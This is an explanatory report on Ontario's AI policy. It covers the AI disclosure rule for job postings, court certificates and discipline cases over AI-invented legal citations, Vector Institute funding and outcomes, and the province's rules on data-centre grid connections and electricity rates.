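Anyone can report a suspected breach by sending the employer's name and address, with a copy of the posting or a link to it, to a dedicated ministry email address. Depending on the provision, the ministry can issue a compliance order, issue a notice of contravention with a monetary penalty, or prosecute. On conviction, an individual faces a fine of up to $100,000, up to 12 months in prison, or both. A corporation faces a fine of up to $100,000 for a first conviction, $250,000 for a second and $500,000 for any later one.

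Violations of the AI disclosure rule are hard to detect because a posting that wrongly omits the AI statement looks the same as one from an employer that doesn't use AI. By contrast, anyone can see when a posting lacks a salary range, which the same part of the Act usually requires. Complaints about AI will probably have to come from people who know how the firm hires, unless inspectors check for themselves. The ministry's guide gives no figures for complaints, orders or fines in 2026, so it can't be used to judge how many employers comply.

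### Is disclosure enough?

The rule does not give applicants a right to an explanation or a human review of a rejection, and employers do not have to audit their software for bias. An applicant who suspects discrimination can still complain under the Human Rights Code, but the job posting may include only one sentence about the employer's use of AI. The rule also leaves terms undefined, so two employers using the same interview-summary tool could in good faith reach different conclusions about whether they must disclose it.

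Starting small is defensible because applicants previously had no general right to know even this much. The Ontario Human Rights Commission, commenting on Bill 149, called the disclosure "a positive first step". The ministry describes the requirement as the first of its kind in Canada, according to Brockville Chamber's *New requirements for publicly advertised job postings*. Compliance costs employers little, and the disclosure can help applicants before a decision as well as after one. For example, an applicant whose disability has left gaps in her work history could ask for accommodation before the software ranks her.

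That makes the rule a reasonable way to prompt questions. It would do more if employers had to answer them. Requiring employers to name a contact person and say whether a human reviews rejections would add perhaps two lines to a posting.

### The certificate in a factum

A factum is the written argument that a party files before a hearing. The Government of Ontario's *O. Reg. 384/24* (2024) added rule 4.06.1(2.1) to the Rules of Civil Procedure, which govern civil lawsuits. Every factum must now include a statement in which the signer certifies that they are satisfied every cited authority is authentic. The party's lawyer, or someone the lawyer has specifically authorised, must sign it. According to the Ontario Bar Association's *Amendments to the Rules of Civil Procedure (O. Reg 384/24)* (2024), the rule took effect on 1 December 2024 and also applies to people who represent themselves.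 The same regulation requires certification of expert reports.

Lawyers sign the same certificate whether or not they use a chatbot. Other bodies ask for disclosure instead. Since 30 March 2026, the Ontario Land Tribunal has required a declaration in the first paragraph of any document with AI-generated content, as the Ontario Bar Association's *Ontario Land Tribunal* (2026) explains. The Federal Court expects a similar declaration, according to the American College of Trial Lawyers' *Canadian Guidelines Regarding Trial Lawyers Use of AI* (2026). A declaration gives readers a reason to check the document more carefully, but it doesn't show that anyone has checked the citations. The certificate addresses invented cases better because it makes a named person responsible for them.

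On 12 February 2026, the Ontario Superior Court of Justice also announced practice directions, its instructions to people who appear before it, on AI in civil, family and criminal cases (*New Practice Directions on the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The civil direction allows AI tools but keeps counsel and litigants responsible for accuracy, according to Hull & Hull's *Artificial Intelligence and the Consolidated Civil Practice Directions* (2026).

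The Law Society of Ontario, which licenses and disciplines lawyers and paralegals, published a white paper in April 2024 with guidance on how the existing conduct rules apply to generative AI. Under those rules, lawyers must protect client information, supervise staff who use AI, avoid misleading a court and understand a tool well enough to use it competently. Lawyers who ignore the white paper commit misconduct only if they also break the rules.

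### Ko v. Li

The best-known Ontario case on invented citations began with a motion by a Toronto lawyer, Jisuh Lee, whose client wanted to set aside a divorce order and remove an estate trustee. Sookman (2025), in *AI Hallucinations Lawyers*, reproduces the judge's first endorsement, or short written reasons (2025 ONSC 2766). Lee's factum, dated 25 April 2025, cited four cases with links to CanLII, a free database of Canadian law:

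- *Alam v. Shah*, where the link opened a commercial real estate case
- *DaCosta v. DaCosta*, where the link opened an error page
- *Meschino Estate v. Meschino*, where the link opened a wrongful dismissal case
- *Johnson v. Lanka*, a real case in which the court refused to remove the trustees, although the factum claimed that it had removed one

Justice Fred Myers discovered the problem when he followed the links to the first two cases, which Lee had relied on in oral argument. The links failed, and he could not find either case on CanLII. He asked Lee whether AI had prepared the factum. She said her office did not usually do that, but she would have to check with her clerk. The endorsement records this answer, though later press accounts report a flat denial. After the hearing, Myers checked the other citations and searched for the three missing cases on Westlaw, Quicklaw and Google, but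 found none of them.

The judge ordered Lee to show cause why he should not cite her for contempt of court. McCarthy Tétrault's *Deterring AI hallucinations* links that order to the certificate rule, but in his endorsement the judge relied on lawyers' older and broader duties to read cases before citing them, review work prepared by staff or software, and never mislead the court.

Lee then wrote to the court that her staff had used ChatGPT. She apologised and promised at least six hours of training in ethics and technology. Myers accepted the apology in a decision of 20 May (2025 ONSC 2965), but a Law Society investigator then asked Lee to name the staff member. She had not employed an associate since 2020. She at first declined to co-operate, then admitted that she had prepared the factum herself.

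In September 2025 Lee also admitted to the court that she had misled it. WeirFoulds' *The Saga of Ko v. Li* (2025) reports that Myers treated the false statements as a possible new contempt and referred the matter to the Attorney General (2025 ONSC 6785). In January 2026 the Ontario Superior Court of Justice renamed the proceeding *His Majesty the King v. Jisuh Lee* to reflect its criminal nature, according to its endorsement in *Ko v. Li* (2026). The case was still open in July.

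That month the Law Society Tribunal, which hears discipline cases, suspended Lee for six months from 17 July and ordered her to pay the Law Society $10,000. *Law Society Tribunal temporarily suspends lawyer’s license after finding she lied* (Mach, 2026) quotes a warning against concluding that misusing AI by itself leads to a six-month suspension. The tribunal's reasons, published later, support that warning. Law Times' *‘Out of character’* reports that the tribunal held that using AI to help prepare submissions is not misconduct in itself. It faulted Lee for failing to verify the result, and was more troubled by her repeated lies to the court and the regulator. Lee and the Law Society had jointly proposed the six-month suspension. The tribunal also gave weight to her remorse, her clean 30-year record and her unpaid work for the client, so the case is a poor guide to the penalty another lawyer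 would get.

### Real cases, invented quotations

The most practically useful 2026 ruling for lawyers is probably *Kapahi Real Estate Inc. v. Elite Real Estate Club of Toronto Inc* (2026), which Myers of the Ontario Superior Court of Justice released on 10 March. The respondents' lawyer had filed a reply factum that cited real cases correctly, but seven of its paragraphs contained invented quotations from those cases, including one attributed to a leading Supreme Court of Canada decision. None of the invented quotations had a paragraph number, which lawyers usually give so that readers can find the passage. The factum also lacked the certificate.

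The lawyer denied using AI and blamed carelessness and misreading. Myers could not see how anyone could produce seven quotations by misreading, but he did not find that AI was involved. He chose not to start contempt proceedings, partly because a judge cannot examine computer metadata or cross-examine the lawyer as a prosecutor could. He referred the decision to the Law Society.

*Kapahi* showed that the 2024 certificate did not cover false quotations. Every case in the factum was authentic, so a lawyer could have signed the certificate truthfully and still have filed seven false quotations. The Government of Ontario's *O. Reg. 275/26* (2026), filed on 12 August, replaces it with a certificate that covers quotations as well as authorities. Even the new certificate would not have covered the factum's use of *Johnson v. Lanka*, a real case that it cited, without quoting, for the opposite of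 what the court decided. That kind of error falls under the duty not to mislead the court.

Penalties and the number of cases have both risen. In June 2026 the tribunal ordered Shahryar Mazaheri, a suspended lawyer representing himself, to pay the Law Society $31,150 in costs after he relied on invented cases. Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) reports that this was the highest such award in Canada. Courtready, a group that tracks these decisions, counted seven in 2024, 87 in 2025 and 74 in the first half of 2026. About 81% involved people without a lawyer. Some of the increase may come from judges and opponents checking more often rather than from people filing more invented cases.

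Law Times' *Ontario judges weigh AI's risks and rewards in the courts* (2026) quotes Justice Joseph Kenkel as saying that AI now helps people representing themselves understand the issues and argue much better. Myers wanted the court's filing portal to detect invented citations automatically, which would help those people most, since they're the least able to check a legal database. The factum certificate does not cover fabricated evidence. Draft amendments to rule 53 would distinguish evidence that a party acknowledges is AI-generated from unacknowledged material such as deepfakes, according to LexisNexis' *Balancing innovation, integrity and access to justice*.

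### Checks before signing

No official checklist accompanies the certificate, but the errors in *Ko v. Li* and *Kapahi* suggest what a lawyer should do before signing:

1. Search for every authority in a legal database, by name and by citation, instead of trusting the link in the draft.
2. Check that the court, year and judge match. The *Kapahi* factum credited one decision to the wrong judge.
3. Read the decision, including the result, and confirm that it supports the point.
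4. Find each quotation in the original, compare it word for word and add the paragraph number.
5. Ask everyone who worked on the factum which tools they used, so that any answer to the judge will be true.
6. Include the certificate in its current wording, and check whether the particular court or tribunal also wants a declaration of AI use.

If an error surfaces after filing, the lawyer should tell the court and the other side at once. In his first *Ko v. Li* endorsement, Myers contrasted Lee's silence after the hearing with the conduct of a British Columbia lawyer who had also cited fake cases but caught the mistake before the hearing, apologised to everyone and withdrew the document.

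## How Ontario funds AI research and decides which data centres get power

Ontario also shapes AI by helping to pay for the Vector Institute and by controlling access to the electricity grid. Since December 2025, a statute has let it set conditions on which large data centres may connect.

### What the Vector Institute does and who pays

The Vector Institute has supported machine-learning research since 2017 and helps hospitals, companies and start-ups use the results. Its *Annual report 2025-26* lists 57 faculty members, mostly university professors and some outside Ontario. The institute also awards scholarships, recognises universities' AI master's degrees, trains its sponsors' staff and advises start-ups through its FastLane programme.

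Provincial support has been uneven (all amounts are in Canadian dollars):

- **2017:** Ontario made a founding grant.
- **2019:** The provincial government, which had changed hands the year before, withdrew $20 million.
- **June 2023:** The province promised up to $27 million from a $107 million programme for critical technologies, as Vector Institute (2023) announced.
- **2024-25:** The institute recorded $8.1 million in provincial grants, up from $6.5 million a year earlier.

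The $27 million is a maximum, and the 2024-25 grants may include part of it, so adding the two could count some money twice. Vector Institute's *2024-25 Financials*, the latest audited accounts, show most clearly who funds the institute and cover the year to 31 March 2025.

| Source | Revenue | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ontario | $8.1 million | 22% |
| Ottawa | $14.1 million | 38% |
| Industry sponsors | $9.1 million | 25% |
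| Investment income and other | $5.5 million | 15% |

The federal government therefore gives the Vector Institute considerably more than Ontario does, and so do the sponsors, which include the large banks, Google and Nvidia. The institute spent $42.7 million that year, $5.9 million more than it received. Most of that gap corresponds to $5.4 million of spending under a federal computing programme. The institute still had $48.4 million in net assets.

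### What the money has produced

Scholarships are the Vector Institute's easiest output to trace to the province. The institute awarded 100 scholarships worth $17,500 each for 2026-27, with support from Ontario's economic development ministry (Vector Institute, 2026). It awarded 120 the year before.

The province also set a goal of 1,000 AI master's graduates a year, and Ontario's universities have passed it five years in a row, with 1,113 graduates in 2025-26. But that total covers only degrees that the institute recognises, including several in management analytics. The list grew from 28 programmes in the annual report to 30 in the May 2026 scholarship announcement. When the institute recognises an existing degree, its graduates are added to the count even if the university hasn't trained any more people.

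In the annual report, the chief executive writes that 91% of "Vector-trained" graduates build their careers in Ontario. The data later in the report show that this figure covers only employed graduates, which leaves out anyone without a job or still studying.

The institute also surveys the province's AI industry each year, with support from the consulting firm Deloitte Canada. The Vector Institute's *Ontario AI snapshot 2025-26* (2026) shows that money and companies came in while jobs and research spending fell.

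| Measure | 2025-26 | Change in a year |
|---|---|---|
| New AI companies | 121 | +73% |
| Venture capital and private investment | $3.9 billion | +50% |
| Professionals who need AI skills | 71,167 | +61% |
| AI jobs created | 5,813 | −66% |
| AI jobs retained | 23,305 | −41% |
| Research and development funding | $796 million | −23% |

The institute attributes the falls in jobs to AI use spreading among non-technical staff while technical work building the core technology declined. Its annual report repeats both job totals and gives the percentage increases for new companies and investment, but it leaves out the falls, including a two-thirds drop in job creation.

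Apart from the audited accounts, all these figures are the institute's own reports about itself or the industry it exists to promote. They don't show what provincial funding caused. Investors might well have put more money into Ontario's AI companies without the institute, and the institute can't fairly be blamed for the lost jobs either. A better test would compare scholarship winners with applicants who narrowly missed out, or FastLane companies with similar ones the programme turned away. The annual report relies on company testimonials instead.

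### Ontario beside Quebec and Alberta

The Vector Institute is one of three hubs that will support the federal government's 2026 AI strategy, according to Arts Incubator. The others are Mila in Montreal, which grew out of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's research group, and the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii) in Edmonton, known for work on systems that learn by trial and reward. The institutes have asked Ottawa for $434 million. Ottawa's decision may matter more to the Vector Institute than the next provincial grant, because so much of its revenue is federal.

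Several of the Vector Institute's faculty members work at the University of British Columbia, so its 451 research papers in 2025-26 do not measure Ontario's output alone. Ranking the three institutes by papers would therefore be a poor way to judge which province spends its money best.

### The AI Industrial Strategy

The province launched its AI Industrial Strategy at the Vector Institute on 30 November 2026. By 2031 it wants:

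- 115,000 new AI-related jobs
- 500 new AI firms
- more than $100 billion of investment in the AI supply chain
- 65% of businesses using AI
- more than five new large AI data centres

Ontario's economic development minister, Vic Fedeli, also wants to double venture capital investment in AI and spending on research and development, according to *Ontario proposes higher electricity rates for AI data centres* (Freeman, 2026). Venture capital investment was $3.9 billion last year, so doubling it would bring it to about $7.8 billion a year.

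The jobs target is much harder to reach than the company target. At last year's rate of 121 new companies, Ontario would reach 500 in just over four years without any new policy. Meeting the jobs target would take about 23,000 new jobs a year for five years, four times the 5,813 that the institute's survey found. Even the previous year's total, about 17,000, would fall short. The strategy may define an AI job more broadly than the survey does, which would make the target easier to reach but less meaningful.

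The strategy's forecast of $122 billion in extra economic output by 2035 matches a Deloitte study that the Vector Institute commissioned and described in *New study reveals AI’s $100B economic impact across Canada* (2025). Deloitte is also one of the institute's sponsors. Both have an interest in AI adoption, so the province shouldn't treat the forecast as independent support for its plan, though that interest doesn't make the forecast wrong.

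The Canadian Shield Institute gave the strategy four out of ten, which matches its four yes answers to ten yes-or-no questions. It answered yes on diversifying supply chains, building industrial capacity, supporting innovation and training workers, and called the training commitments some of the clearest it had seen in a government AI policy. It answered no on jobs because the strategy does not explain how the province will create them. Instead, the strategy cites an existing programme's record of 65,000 jobs, which includes both new and "protected" jobs.

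The institute also objected that the strategy relies on existing programmes to keep intellectual property in Canada, and that it doesn't address market concentration or customers' right to switch providers. It also questioned the "Buy Ontario" purchasing policy. A company can qualify through its number of employees or the location of its head office, so a foreign firm's subsidiary could benefit from a policy meant to build up local companies.

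### Why the province wants to choose among data centres

Developers have asked to connect far more data centres than Ontario can easily supply with power. The Ontario Ministry of Energy and Mines estimated in an August consultation notice, *Economic and Strategic Assessment Framework for New Data Centres* (2026), that requests could total more than 10,000 megawatts (MW). Ontario's total electricity demand recently peaked at about 25,000 MW. An earlier count of the requests, in Torys' *How are provincial energy regulators and operators navigating increasing demand*, was 6,500 MW.

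Many of those projects may never be built. Five 100 MW centres would meet most of the strategy's data-centre target and use 500 MW, a twentieth of the queue.

Long-range demand is also uncertain. Syed (2026), in *Ontario's big energy plans, explained*, reports that the energy minister, Stephen Lecce, is planning for electricity demand to grow by 90% by 2050, a high-growth path. Torys put data centres' share of new demand over the next ten years at 13%. Population growth, electric vehicles, heating, factories and mines are also expected to add to demand. Syed warns that if the growth doesn't come, customers could end up paying for power stations they don't need.

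### The law behind the minister's power

Bill 40, the Protect Ontario by Securing Affordable Energy for Generations Act, 2025, received Royal Assent on 11 December 2025. Its changes to the Electricity Act, 1998 took effect the same day, according to the law firm BLG (2026). The changes let cabinet set requirements by regulation for specified kinds of data centres. Companies that run transmission and distribution lines must not connect or reconnect a data centre that fails to meet the requirements that apply to it (Mondaq, *Bill 40, Protect Ontario by Securing Affordable Energy for Generations Act, 2025*).

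Under Bill 40, the energy minister's approval for a connection is required only once a regulation makes it mandatory. News reports often simplify this. The Narwhal, for example, wrote that the bill gives the minister power to reject a connection. The ministry first proposed a regulation requiring approval in September 2025 and was still "considering drafting" one in August 2026. On 30 November, Freeman described the minister's authority to approve connections conditionally as coming under further legislation. EDSTA's AI duties also await regulations.

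The August notice came with the Government of Ontario's *Data Centre Playbook* (2026), a draft for public comment. The draft set out three principles: data centres must invest substantially in Ontario and their host communities, they must pay the full cost of their electricity, and the province will offer only non-financial help, such as assistance with permits. The final Playbook followed on 30 November.

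### How a project would get a connection

Ontario has traditionally connected customers on a "first-come, first-served" basis. Harricks and Shyaka, of the law firm Gowling WLG, expect the Playbook to replace that with an assessment, which the draft divided into two parts.

The *system impact assessment* deals with the grid: whether a connection is feasible, what new equipment it would need, and how the developer would cover the cost. It also considers any plan to generate power on site. The *strategic priority assessment* deals with everything else, under three headings:

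- **Economic development:** good jobs, investment, tax revenue, local suppliers, and computing power that smaller Ontario businesses can use.
- **Data security and digital sovereignty:** protection for sensitive data and critical systems, with a preference for Canadian owners and operators.
- **Communities and public confidence:** local benefits, training and public engagement, with little strain on municipal services and limited noise, water use and pollution.

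The draft didn't say how much each heading counts. In The Pointer's *‘Huge gaps’ in Doug Ford’s data centre plan, advocates say* (2026), one critic, Guha, welcomed a provincial process because municipalities often have no idea how to judge these applications, but could not tell whether economic benefits might outweigh the other headings. The draft also left unclear whether a project must pass every heading or only outrank its rivals. McCarthy Tétrault's *Ontario launches Data Centre Playbook* read it as requiring projects to meet all three, while REMI Network's *New split for global adjustment costs explored* described a ranking. A developer would need to know which applies when deciding how much to spend on, say, an apprenticeship scheme.

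The final Playbook applies the criteria to projects over 50 MW whose application began on or after 3 June 2025. The government introduced Bill 40 that month, so later applicants had some warning. A separate rate class, a group of customers charged under the same pricing rules, would cover every data centre over 1 MW, old or new.

| Data centre | Playbook criteria for a new connection | Proposed rate class |
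|---|---|---|
| 100 MW, applied October 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| 60 MW, applied May 2025 | No | Yes |
| 40 MW, applied 2026 | No | Yes |
| 5 MW, already running | No | Yes |

A 50 MW threshold gives developers a reason to propose 49 MW or to split a large site into two applications. The regulation will need a rule on linked projects for the criteria to apply to the biggest developments.

### What the new rate class would change

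The main target is a charge called the Global Adjustment, which covers the cost of generation contracts, regulated generation rates and conservation programmes. Most customers pay it according to how much electricity they use. Large customers in the Industrial Conservation Initiative (ICI) pay according to their share of demand during the five busiest hours of the year, so they can save a lot by using less electricity in just those hours.

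A data centre that draws 100 MW in each of the five peak hours, when the whole system draws 25,000 MW, pays 0.4% of the Global Adjustment. If it used batteries to cut its grid draw to 20 MW in those hours, its share would fall to 0.08%, even if it drew 100 MW for the rest of the year. The contracts still have to be paid for, so other customers would cover the difference. The discount encourages lower peaks, which mean fewer power stations, but a data centre that runs day and night also adds to the need for generation in all the other hours.

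The August proposal would have barred data centres in the new class from the ICI but left existing centres on their current rates. By 30 November the province had extended the class to existing centres. It also announced surcharges to pay for any new power plants and transmission lines that data centres require. Both measures need the legislation that the province announced that day, so neither is in effect yet.

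The surcharges would protect other customers from the cost of connecting a data centre that opens and stays open. They would protect customers less if the province built a power station for a centre and the owner then cancelled it, because there would be nobody to bill. Financial guarantees before construction would cover that risk better than a surcharge.

### A worked example: 100 MW

Suppose a developer applied in October 2025 for a 100 MW data centre that will run at 90% of its capacity on average. The Playbook criteria would apply because the project exceeds 50 MW and the developer applied after the cut-off. The developer would start at the province's new online intake portal. The data centre would also fall into the new rate class, and the developer might owe surcharges.

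Over a year the centre would use:

100 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.9 = 788,400 megawatt-hours (MWh)

The Pembina Institute's *Ontario data centre framework points Canadian policy in a constructive direction* (2026) cites modelling by the consulting firm Dunsky on the cost of powering a data centre in Ontario. For roughly equivalent service, renewables with storage averaged $126 per MWh and gas $148. At those prices, the centre's power would cost about $99 million a year from renewables with storage, or $117 million from gas.

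These are modelled generation costs, not the new rate class's prices, so they don't predict the centre's grid bill. They matter most to a developer planning its own supply, which the draft Playbook would take into account. The advantage would disappear if renewables and storage cost about 17% more than Dunsky assumes.

Pembina, a clean-energy think tank, called the final Playbook "a measured example" of what governments need to do. It particularly welcomed environmental performance as a factor in approval, which few other provinces consider. But it wanted details on how the province will assess environmental impact and help data centres use clean power. Those details matter because a developer can reduce its demand on the grid by burning gas on site. Pembina reports that 93% of energy supply deals for AI in Canada favour fossil fuels, far more than elsewhere.

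### Objections from operators and municipalities

Data-centre operators can reasonably object to being singled out. A factory that draws the same power at the same hours puts the same load on the grid, yet Lecce said that data centres would pay more than steel or car makers. Charging data centres the full cost of their power is a different policy from charging them more than other industries. A full-cost policy would justify a higher rate only to the extent that data centres cause higher costs, and the province would need to publish those costs to show that the rate matches them.

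Owners of existing centres have another complaint, because they chose their sites under the old rates, which the August proposal would have left unchanged. Existing centres in the ICI account for only 100 to 200 MW, so moving them raises little money compared with the projects still in the queue. The low threshold also brings in small operators. Quebec's special rate starts at 5 MW, according to The Narwhal. In its August consultation, Ontario asked who should be exempt, which matters to hospitals and universities with large server rooms.

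Other critics think the province is too eager to build. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a think tank, asked who benefits from the "best" data centres that Ontario wants to attract, and pointed to price rises of more than 200% for some residents in the United States. That figure covers only the worst-affected customers, but Lecce also cited American price rises as a reason for the new charges.

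Some municipalities, including Mississauga and Oakville, have passed temporary data centre moratoriums, according to The Canadian Press' *Ontario to charge data centres higher electricity rates* (2026). Residents there and elsewhere worry about noise, air and water pollution, and higher utility bills.

The province says data centres must make "substantial investments" in their host communities, but it has announced no plan to give municipalities a veto. A council's opposition could count against a project under the draft's heading on public confidence. The province has not published weights, so a council in Oakville, for example, cannot know how much its opposition would count against a developer's promise of jobs.
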